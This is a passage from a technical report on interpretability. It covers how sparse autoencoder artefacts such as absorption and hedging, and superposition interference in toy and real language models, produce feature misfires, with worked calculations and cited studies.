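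Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, also counts partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction.

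### Hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both features. If there is room for only one, a blend of the two gives a lower reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in an SAE with a single feature.

Suppose again that property A occurs in 25% of inputs and property B in 5%, always together with A. If the SAE's one direction is exactly A, the SAE copies A perfectly but always misses B, and its average squared error is 0.05. If the direction tilts to include about a quarter as much B as A, the SAE copies A slightly worse but recovers part of B, and the error falls to 0.038 (ignoring the SAE's constants). Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on such data, and its direction also included about a quarter as much B as A.

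In this example, B never occurs without A, so the blend causes no false firings. If A and B only tend to occur together, an input with B alone can weakly activate the feature for A. The researcher then sees a misfire that the model did not make. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a slight angle caused their weak misfires, and this blending could be the source of that angle. If B is less common when A is present, the SAE mixes a negative amount of B into the feature for A, which lowers that feature's activation whenever B is present. In the toy experiments, a strong sparsity penalty removed the positive blend but not the negative one.

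Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by training an SAE, adding 64 features to it, and then training both the enlarged version and the original further on the same text. If the old features had been carrying parts of the new ones, their directions should shift as the new features took over those parts. The researchers measured how much of the shift lay along the new directions and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. Hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero. Because the method measures changes in direction, its results can't be converted into a number of misfires.

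In one trial, the only feature added came to track the stylesheets that web pages load. The existing feature that lost the most to it tracked `rel`, an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

A wider dictionary has less hedging but more absorption, so changing the size alone can't remove both. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but the small dictionaries have more hedging. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training improved several test scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

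### Too few or too many active features

Anyone who trains an SAE must also choose its L0, the average number of features active per token. *Sparse but Wrong* tested different values of L0 on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was affected.

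The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Mixing correlated features lets a few active features account for more of the activations, so training moves away from the correct directions even when it starts there. Researchers who choose between SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 could therefore reject the correct one.

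SAE features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B worked best as classifiers, on average across more than 100 tasks, at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the best L0 depends on the property being detected. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter features in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. *Sparse but Wrong* also suggests that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others in the same SAE.

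The choice of L0 affects how many misfires a researcher finds. On both the first-letter task and the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, features learned at a low L0 had high precision but missed many cases, while those learned at a high L0 caught more cases but fired wrongly more often.

*SynthSAEBench* also gives the best estimate of how much error the SAE adds, because its true features are known. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974, with a precision of 98%. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information, and the SAE itself caused most of its errors. The comparison favours the probes because they had the correct labels, while the SAEs had no labels and only 4,096 features to cover 16,384, although SAEs for real models are probably too narrow as well.

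### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE's features reflect what a model has learned, they should look much worse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and on the models as they were before any training.

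The researchers took 100 features from each SAE and had a language model write a description of each. The language model then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's encoding, and the scores fell almost to chance. The smallest random models scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier comparison on one-layer models.

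A random network can still preserve information about which word it received. The word "cat" enters with the same encoding each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "cat", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties. The interpretability score does not reflect this difference.

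A high average score or high precision for a simple property therefore can't show that an SAE has recovered what the model learned. But the result doesn't mean that the features of trained models are spurious. A feature that fires on "cat" in a random network does track "cat", and Heap and colleagues accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. Their result also doesn't undermine evidence from ablation, such as the effect of the "short" feature on the first-letter answer.

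### Whether features are the right units

Some researchers, including people who work on SAEs, doubt that a model's computation divides into features with fixed meanings. They accept that models represent many properties as directions, but question whether models represent everything this way and whether people can state each direction's meaning without reference to the rest of the model. Finding a direction for one property, such as Arabic script, doesn't support either of these broader claims.

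A model might keep an internal counter that plays a clear part in a calculation but corresponds to nothing in the text. Someone reading the inputs that activate it would see what look like random misfires. A feature's meaning might also depend on the computation that uses it. In small Pythia models, some SAE features encode whether a noun is singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, but seem to mean something narrower when judged by the general text that activates them most strongly. A system can also act on knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program that picks a move by searching through thousands of positions may not store the reason in any single place.

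A larger dictionary may not help. If a model represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a wide SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. Some evidence suggests that SAE features can be combinations of this kind. *A is for Absorption* cites an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

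*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial data whose features are all directions. The SAEs still fail to recover them, so poor SAE results on real models are not evidence that those models lack such features. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is the SAE. That conclusion is secure for the artificial data, but a real model could lack such features even if the SAE is also at fault.

Another reply is that features can be useful without describing the model completely. Ablating "short" shows that a particular direction affected a particular answer, which is true however the rest of the model works. The objection is much stronger against attempts to prove a model safe by listing all its features and finding none dangerous. It also makes any count of misfires based on a general label less reliable, since a firing that looks wrong across ordinary text may be correct in the computation that uses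 it.

### Separating artefacts from misfires

Training the same kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a randomised copy of the model gives a baseline for precision. If a feature with the same label is just as precise in the randomised copy, the precision measured in the trained model is no evidence that the model learned the property the label describes.

Training several SAEs on the real model, with different random starts, widths and values of L0, shows which errors depend on the choice of SAE. A weak misfire that disappears in wider SAEs was probably hedging, and a missed case that appears only in wider ones was probably absorption. An error that persists in every SAE could still be an artefact, because they share a training objective that can favour the same error.

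Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which SAE to trust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one SAE design from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and *Sparse but Wrong* shows that reconstruction scores can favour the wrong dictionary. On nine other scores, a different variant won for each of the three starts. Two kinds of score in the *SAEBench* suite fell at some settings as the SAEs trained for longer.

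The most direct check is to train a linear probe on the model's activations, with labels that don't come from the SAE, and apply it to the disputed inputs. If the probe is right where the SAE feature is wrong, the model had the correct information and the SAE is the likely source of the error. If both are wrong on the same inputs, the misfire is more likely to be in the model itself.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so the researcher still has to ablate the direction and see whether the output changes. When Chanin and colleagues ablate an SAE feature, they add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations so that only the chosen feature changes. The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. After layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first-letter information at the word has little effect, even though the model relies on that information for the answer,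 because the model has already copied it to the end of the prompt.

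## How features that share dimensions set each other off

Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, can cause misfires in the model's own activations. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the readout of others. This unwanted signal is called interference, and if enough of it adds up, a feature fires even though it is absent from the input.

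### A network small enough to calculate

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied interference in a network that only compresses a list of features and restores it. Each input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to store the list in $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$:

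$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The network reads each feature back along the same direction, so the readout of feature $i$ before the ReLU is

$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i.$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers chose. Real models have no list of features to reconstruct, but their layers also have to read features out of shared activations, which produces a similar sum.

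Without the ReLU, storing an extra feature never pays. The interference costs at least as much as the feature is worth, so the network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because the correct readout for an absent feature is zero, and the ReLU turns every negative total into zero. If only feature $i$ is present, at full strength, the loss from interference is

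$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

Negative overlaps add nothing to this sum, and neither do small positive overlaps when the bias is negative. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are present at once, which happens less often as the features become sparser.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in a network with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

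### Dropping a feature, sharing a dimension or separating it

The network switches abruptly between these arrangements. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, equals 1 with probability $p$, and occurs independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. There are three natural arrangements:

| Arrangement | Error | Expected loss |
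|---|---|---|
| Store only the first feature | The second always reads 0 | $I p$ |
| Store only the second feature | The first always reads 0 | $p$ |
| Store both in opposite directions | Both read 0 when both are present | $(1+I)\,p^2$ |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the case of two equally important features that could share a dimension. If each feature is present with probability $p$, dropping one gives a loss of $p$ and sharing gives a loss of $2p^2$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below 1/2. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 1/11. Above that, the network does best to give the dimension to the more important feature and drop the other.

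At these limits, the best arrangement jumps from one row of the table to another, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss from each ten, and found similar sharp boundaries.

The calculation compares only the arrangements that someone thought to include. Shi and colleagues point to a later comment on the work by Tom McGrath, who found another arrangement when both features are important and often present. The network gives both features the same direction, with a weight of about 0.71 each. When one feature is present alone at full strength, the network then outputs 0.5 for both. Training can therefore settle on an arrangement in which each feature sets off the other whenever it appears alone.

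Features in opposite directions can't set each other off, because each lowers the other's readout. They cause missed detections instead. However, $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ directions with no positive overlap between any two. Two dimensions can hold four such features, and adding a fifth makes misfires possible.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon's five features, labelled A to E in order around the circle, each have a direction of length one. Neighbours are 72° apart, so their overlap is $\cos 72° \approx 0.309$. Features two places apart, such as A and C, are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. In this example, every feature has a bias of −0.31, just enough to cancel the input from one neighbour at full strength.

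If only A is present, at strength 1, B receives 0.309 of interference. The bias brings this to −0.001, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The same happens to E, A's other neighbour, while C and D receive negative interference and also output zero. The bias also reduces A's correct signal from 1 to 0.69, and if A is present at a strength below 0.31, it doesn't register.

Suppose that A and C are both present at full strength. B is absent, but it is a neighbour of both, so it receives 0.618 and has an output of about 0.31 after the bias. A and C also suppress each other. Each has a total of $1 - 0.809 - 0.31 = -0.119$, which the ReLU sets to zero, so B is the only feature with a nonzero output.

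| Present at strength 1 | Readout of the present features | Readout of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | all 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 each | all 0 |
| A and C | 0 each | B reads 0.31, the others 0 |

The directions of A and C add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along B. The activations are therefore identical to those for B alone at strength 0.618, so no readout could tell the two inputs apart. If the features are sparse, B alone is much more likely than A and C together, so reading the activations as B is reasonable, though wrong in this case. A bias of −0.62 would prevent this misfire, but it would also cut a correct signal of 1 to 0.38.

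The second row of the table shows that interference can also help. When the neighbours A and B are both present, each adds 0.309 to the other, which almost exactly offsets the bias.

B misfires only when two other features are present together, so as features become rarer, its misfires decline faster than B itself does. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 95% of B's firings are correct. If each is present on only 1% of inputs, about 99% are correct. This improvement depends on the number of features staying at five, but a model that can pack rare features more tightly can benefit from storing many more.

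### A hundred thousand features in 4,096 dimensions

For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.309 for neighbours in the pentagon. A single active feature therefore barely interferes with the others, but many active features together can still cause a misfire.

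Suppose a model stores 100,000 features along random directions of length one, and 100 of them are present, each at strength 1. An absent feature receives 100 small contributions, some positive and some negative. Each has an average of zero and a variance of 1/4,096, so their sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.156.$$

The sum closely follows a bell curve. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature misfires if its interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, and the probability of that is about 0.0007. Since 99,900 features are absent, about 69 of them misfire on each input. If all 100 correct features also fire, about 59% of the firings are correct.

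Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the expected number of misfires to about 0.4. It also suppresses about 3 of the 100 correct signals, because negative interference pulls them below the threshold. Weaker signals are suppressed much more often. A feature present at strength 0.6 passes a threshold of 0.5 about 74% of the time, but a threshold of 0.7 only about 26% of the time.

The number of misfires depends heavily on how many features are present:

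| Features present | Standard deviation of interference | Misfires at threshold 0.5 | Misfires at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.156 | 69 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.221 | about 1,180 | 77 |

Doubling the number of features present from 100 to 200 multiplies the misfires at the lower threshold by about 17. A threshold that works on typical text could therefore fail on an input that contains unusually many features.

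These figures assume that the directions are random and that the features present are unrelated and equally strong. They also assume that the model reads each feature along its own direction and applies one fixed threshold. Real models may violate all of these assumptions, so the calculation shows how interference scales but doesn't estimate how often any real model misfires.

Spreading the directions out more evenly would help only a little. Shi and colleagues give $d(d-m)/m$ as a lower bound on the total squared overlap among $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, reaching this bound would lower the standard deviation from 0.156 to about 0.153, and the misfires at a threshold of 0.5 from 69 to about 54. A model could do better by arranging its directions according to which features tend to occur together, since overlap between features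 that never occur together causes less trouble.

The form of the readout matters more. If one fixed linear map has to recover every combination of $k$ active features, the number of dimensions needed grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k$. Shi and colleagues stress that these results hold only under particular conditions on the directions and the permitted error. Even so, the results show that a feature can misfire when the activations contain enough information to avoid it. A single layer of a model can't search for the smallest set, because it only multiplies its input by fixed weights and applies a simple function.

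### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways in which a pair of overlapping features, A and B, can interfere. In alternating interference, A is present and B is absent, but B still has a small readout that the model has to filter out. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to distinguish this from, say, A alone at twice its usual strength.

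Alternating interference is easier to handle because the model only has to separate strong readouts from weak ones, which a threshold does well. With simultaneous interference, a medium or strong readout can mean that A is present, while a weak one means it is absent. Neural network activation functions are much less suited to treating medium and strong values alike.

Alternating and simultaneous interference also differ in how often they occur. If A and B are independent and each is present with a small probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability about $2p$, and both are present with probability $p^2$. The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so as features become rarer, the benefit and the alternating interference shrink at the same rate, while simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly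 determines whether superposition is worthwhile. The pentagon's misfire doesn't fit neatly into either category, because two present features act on an absent third. It is alternating interference from two sources at once, and it occurs about as rarely as simultaneous interference.

Features that can never occur together are ideal for sharing dimensions. A piece of text can't end in both "social security" and "prime factors", so a model can store many such word pairs without interference from two being active at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms in the Pythia language models. They found many that seemed almost perfect when they compared a term only with other pairs that share one of its words. On a larger body of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. All of these neurons had higher recall than precision, which means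 they fired on wrong inputs more often than they missed right ones.

In Pythia 1B, three neurons in one layer each fire on "social security", but each also fires on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Because those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for almost every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. A later layer that adds the three together therefore has an almost clean signal, even though a researcher who looks at only one of the neurons sees frequent misfires.

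Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as the toy model predicts for a network that uses thresholds to remove interference. This evidence is indirect, since large negative biases could have other causes.

Features that vary continuously are harder to store in shared dimensions, because a weak correct signal can look the same as strong interference from another feature. Yes-or-no properties can have the same problem. Whether a text is in French has a definite answer, but a model has to infer it from many small clues, so the feature may behave like a probability. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is one reason they found seemingly dedicated neurons for languages but shared ones for word pairs.

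### How errors pass through several layers

A model also uses its features to compute new ones, so a misfire in one layer can become a false input to the next. Small networks can learn to cancel some of this interference. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each feature, using fewer neurons than it would need if each feature had its own circuit. In one arrangement they found, one feature wrongly raised the output for another, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

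Computation can also rely on averaging. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that detects whether any given pair of yes-or-no features is present. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are present. To test for A and B together, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons are also connected to C and D, and fire wrongly when only those two are present. If few features are present at once, only a small share of the neurons misfire this way, so the average stays low. However, the mathematical guarantee applies only to extremely large networks. For a million features, one factor in the required width is about 25 billion.

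*Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that most constructions of this kind limit interference from irrelevant inputs by using sparse weights, which connect each neuron to only a few inputs. Interference is harder to limit in networks with several layers. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) described how to fit many small networks, or circuits, into one larger network, but underestimated how fast the errors would grow with depth. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected the calculation and changed the design.

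In the corrected version, the large network has $D$ neurons per layer. It contains $T$ circuits that would each need $d$ neurons per layer on their own, and $z$ of them are active on a given input. Signals from the active circuits spill into inactive ones that share their neurons. The weights of the inactive circuits are still in the network, so they can process this spillover and pass it back to the active circuits in the next layer. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, and an experiment with a single computing layer will miss them. Leaving out constant factors, the typical errors are

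$$\text{inactive circuits: } \sqrt{\frac{z d}{D}}, \qquad \text{active circuits from layer } l = 2 \text{ on: } \sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\, z\, T d^2}{D^2}}.$$

The error in inactive circuits stays about the same from layer to layer, while the error in active circuits accumulates. The error in active circuits also grows with the total number of circuits $T$, since any inactive circuit can send noise back into them.

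Even this slow growth requires inactive circuits to suppress small disturbances. If a disturbance leaves a neuron's total below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the error stops there. Without suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, which is more than one whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the network has. These errors limit computation much more than storage. In this design, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with $D$, but the number of circuits it can run grows only with $D^2$.

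*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a similar gap for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. It also gives a design in which errors don't accumulate, because each stage recovers the exact answers and encodes them again before passing them on. The basic version allows at most two input features to be present at once.

#### A test with 557 circuits

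*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected design by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits that would have needed 2,228 neurons on their own. Each circuit repeatedly rotated a pair of numbers by a fixed angle, but only if an on-off signal $\alpha$ was 1. To remove noise from this signal, each layer applied the step function

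$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5),$$

which gives exactly 0 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.75. A circuit that is off and receives 0.2 of interference therefore passes on a clean zero. A single ReLU with the same purpose, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$, would double any error in a signal near 1 at every layer.

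The average circuit did better than guessing for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst cases failed sooner. All 557 circuits worked for two rotations when one was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit failed on some input at the first rotation.

The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. The step function removed small amounts of interference on an inactive circuit's signal, but let some through once the interference exceeded 0.25. Neurons that should have been off then came on and produced more interference, which turned on still more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure".

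In a comment on the post, one of its authors says the design works as long as $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width four, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. The limit grows with the square of $D$, so it is less restrictive in larger networks. These results don't set a limit on what a trained model can do, because the design is meant for circuits of any kind and doesn't correct errors as actively as it could.

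Language models may not contain many independent circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that a model could look up the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France with the same neurons, because both answers are Paris. Confusing the two lookups would then do no harm. The loss also affects whether training produces shared computation. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

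### Interference that carries information

The toy calculations treat features as unrelated, but features in real text are often correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that interference between correlated features can improve a network's output. They used the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues but trained it on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list and then reconstruct it.

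"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions. When both words are present, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas" and makes it more accurate. Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, its overlap with "December" is 0.3, and the bias is −0.1. The readout of "Christmas" is then 0.5 when only "Christmas" appears, 0.8 when both words appear, and 0.2 when only "December" appears.

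That last weak reading is a misfire according to the label "Christmas", but it contains information, because a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. The overlap can lower the training loss if it helps on passages with both words more than it hurts on passages with only "December". An interference weight, by contrast, is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

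Sharing information in this way also requires smaller weights. To store every word separately and filter out the interference, the network needs a direction of length about one for each word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. The best linear compression into 200 dimensions uses only the strongest patterns of correlation, and its squared lengths add up to 200. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, as does having few dimensions. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay made them clear again.

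This seems to conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' observation that toy models avoid overlap between features that often occur together. Much of the difference may come from how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, so that correlated features reinforced one another. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference.

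The two mechanisms can also work together. Real correlations are never perfect, so even a good arrangement produces some false readings, and the networks trained on text still used a ReLU and negative biases to suppress them. Prieto and colleagues knew the correct features because they trained their networks on lists of words. They can't show directly that language models use constructive interference, but it would explain why researchers have found clusters of related features in those models, and the months arranged in a circle.

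Clustering would also change which features misfire. With random directions, the 69 misfires in the earlier calculation are scattered over unrelated features. If related features overlap by 0.3, two of them at full strength push a third past a threshold of 0.5 without any contribution from the other 98. Such misfires would mostly involve concepts close to those in the text, so a reader may find it hard to tell whether the feature or its label is wrong.

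These overlaps are less useful on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well on such inputs. In a collection of company reports, for example, "December" may appear constantly as the end of the financial year and have almost no connection to Christmas. The network would still raise its reading for "Christmas" every time "December" appeared.

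## Why training tolerates misfires

Training minimises the mean loss over all the tokens in the training text. A misfire adds to that mean in proportion to how often it happens and how much it worsens the prediction each time. Suppose a feature misfires on 1 in 100,000 tokens and each misfire raises the loss on that token by 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The mean loss then rises by a millionth of a nat. Reducing the loss by only 0.0001 nats on a word that makes up 5% of the text would lower the mean by five times that amount.

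### How gradient descent weighs an error

Gradient descent adjusts each weight by a small step proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Take a weight $w$ that connects a feature with activation $s$ to the score, or logit, of an output token $j$. The model converts the logits of all tokens into probabilities, and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The slope of the average loss is

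$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,(p_j - y_j)\,\big],$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if token $j$ comes next and 0 otherwise. When the feature misfires and token $j$ does not come next, the contribution is $s\,p_j$, the strength of the firing times the probability that the wrong token ends up with. If the rest of the model already keeps $p_j$ close to zero, the misfire produces almost no gradient, however large the weight is.

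Gradient descent also corrects errors on rare inputs more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone. In ordinary text, the $k$th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. With the paper's step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the errors in predicting what follows that word by $1 - 1/k$. The errors after the most common word disappear in one step, while those after the 1,000th take about 690 steps to halve and those after the 10,000th about 6,900.

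Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Kunstner and Bach approximate Adam by sign descent, which uses only the direction of each gradient. The number of steps needed grows with the square root of the vocabulary size for sign descent, but almost in proportion to the vocabulary size for gradient descent. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simple dataset, that class frequency does not affect sign descent.

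Adam can therefore correct rare errors much faster than their frequency suggests. This probably helps most in the first and last layers, where some parameters belong to a single token. A weight in the middle of the network contributes to many features, and a rare misfire supplies only a small part of its gradient. Adam also doesn't change the loss, so a rare error still matters little when correcting it would make something else worse.

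### Dividing a limited number of dimensions

When features share dimensions, correcting one misfire can cause another. In the pentagon of five features, turning A by 10° away from its neighbour B lowers their overlap from 0.31 to 0.14 but raises A's overlap with its other neighbour, E, from 0.31 to 0.47. With the same bias of −0.31, E now fires at 0.16 whenever A appears alone at full strength, which it did not do before.

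Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off as the division of a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$, whose direction is $W_i$, as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, which means it has a full dimension to itself. Overlap with other features enlarges the denominator and reduces the capacity. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, so the five add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, and once it reaches that limit, a feature can gain capacity only if another loses some.

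When a network divides its capacity so that the loss is as low as possible, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss further. The rule doesn't apply to features so important that they get a whole dimension, or to features that matter so little that they get no capacity. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide its total capacity in any way.

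Scherlis and colleagues worked out the division exactly for a small network. Its task is to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. With the best constant term, the expected squared error is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\|W_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

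The sum on the left measures how far each feature's own effect on the output is from the correct one. The sum on the right comes from pairs of features, to which the network's output responds although the correct answer does not. Scherlis and colleagues call these responses "hallucinated correlations". $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally strong. As features become rarer, $\kappa$ grows, and the best network has more hallucinated correlation in exchange for getting each feature's own effect right.

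When $\kappa$ is above 3, the best network gives a feature its own dimension if its importance exceeds a cutoff $\lambda$ and ignores it if its importance is below $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$. Features with importance between these two values share dimensions. The value of $\lambda$ is set so that the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If each feature is present with probability $p$ and its strength when present is uniformly distributed around zero, $\kappa$ is $1.8/p$.

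| Probability that a feature is present | Kurtosis | Importance at which features share dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | none, since every feature gets a full dimension or nothing |
| 10% | 18 | 12% to 100% of the cutoff |
| 1% | 180 | 1.1% to 100% of the cutoff |

When features are rare, even the best possible weights leave some interference, so more training would not remove it. Simulations with the ReLU and with a smoother activation function showed the same general pattern. But Shi and colleagues point out that the allocation formula depends on independent features and this particular loss. They also stress that capacity describes only how directions are arranged, not how accurately a later layer can read a feature or whether the network uses it. If features are correlated, their interference can even lower the loss, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas".

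The evidence that interference harms real language models is indirect. Liu and others argued in 2025 that if overlap limits a model, its loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as its width $m$ grows, because two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. They fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to open language models, close to the predicted 1. In their review of the argument, Shi and colleagues accept the match as support for a connection but say it does not identify the mechanism.

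### Firing when the property is probably absent

Some misfires would be worth keeping even with unlimited dimensions. A feature usually has to respond to incomplete evidence, and missing the property may cost more than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best decision from expected costs. Let $P$ be the probability that the property is present, given the evidence. Let $c_{FP}$ be the extra cost of firing when it is absent, and $c_{FN}$ the extra cost of not firing when it is present, each compared with the correct response. Firing then has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,c_{FP}$, and not firing has an expected cost of $P\,c_{FN}$. Firing is cheaper when

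$$P > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

If a miss increases the loss 50 times as much as a false alarm, the feature should fire whenever the probability that the input is a correct match exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. On inputs just above this threshold, about 98% of firings are wrong. The feature's overall precision will be higher than 2%, because it also fires on inputs with stronger evidence.

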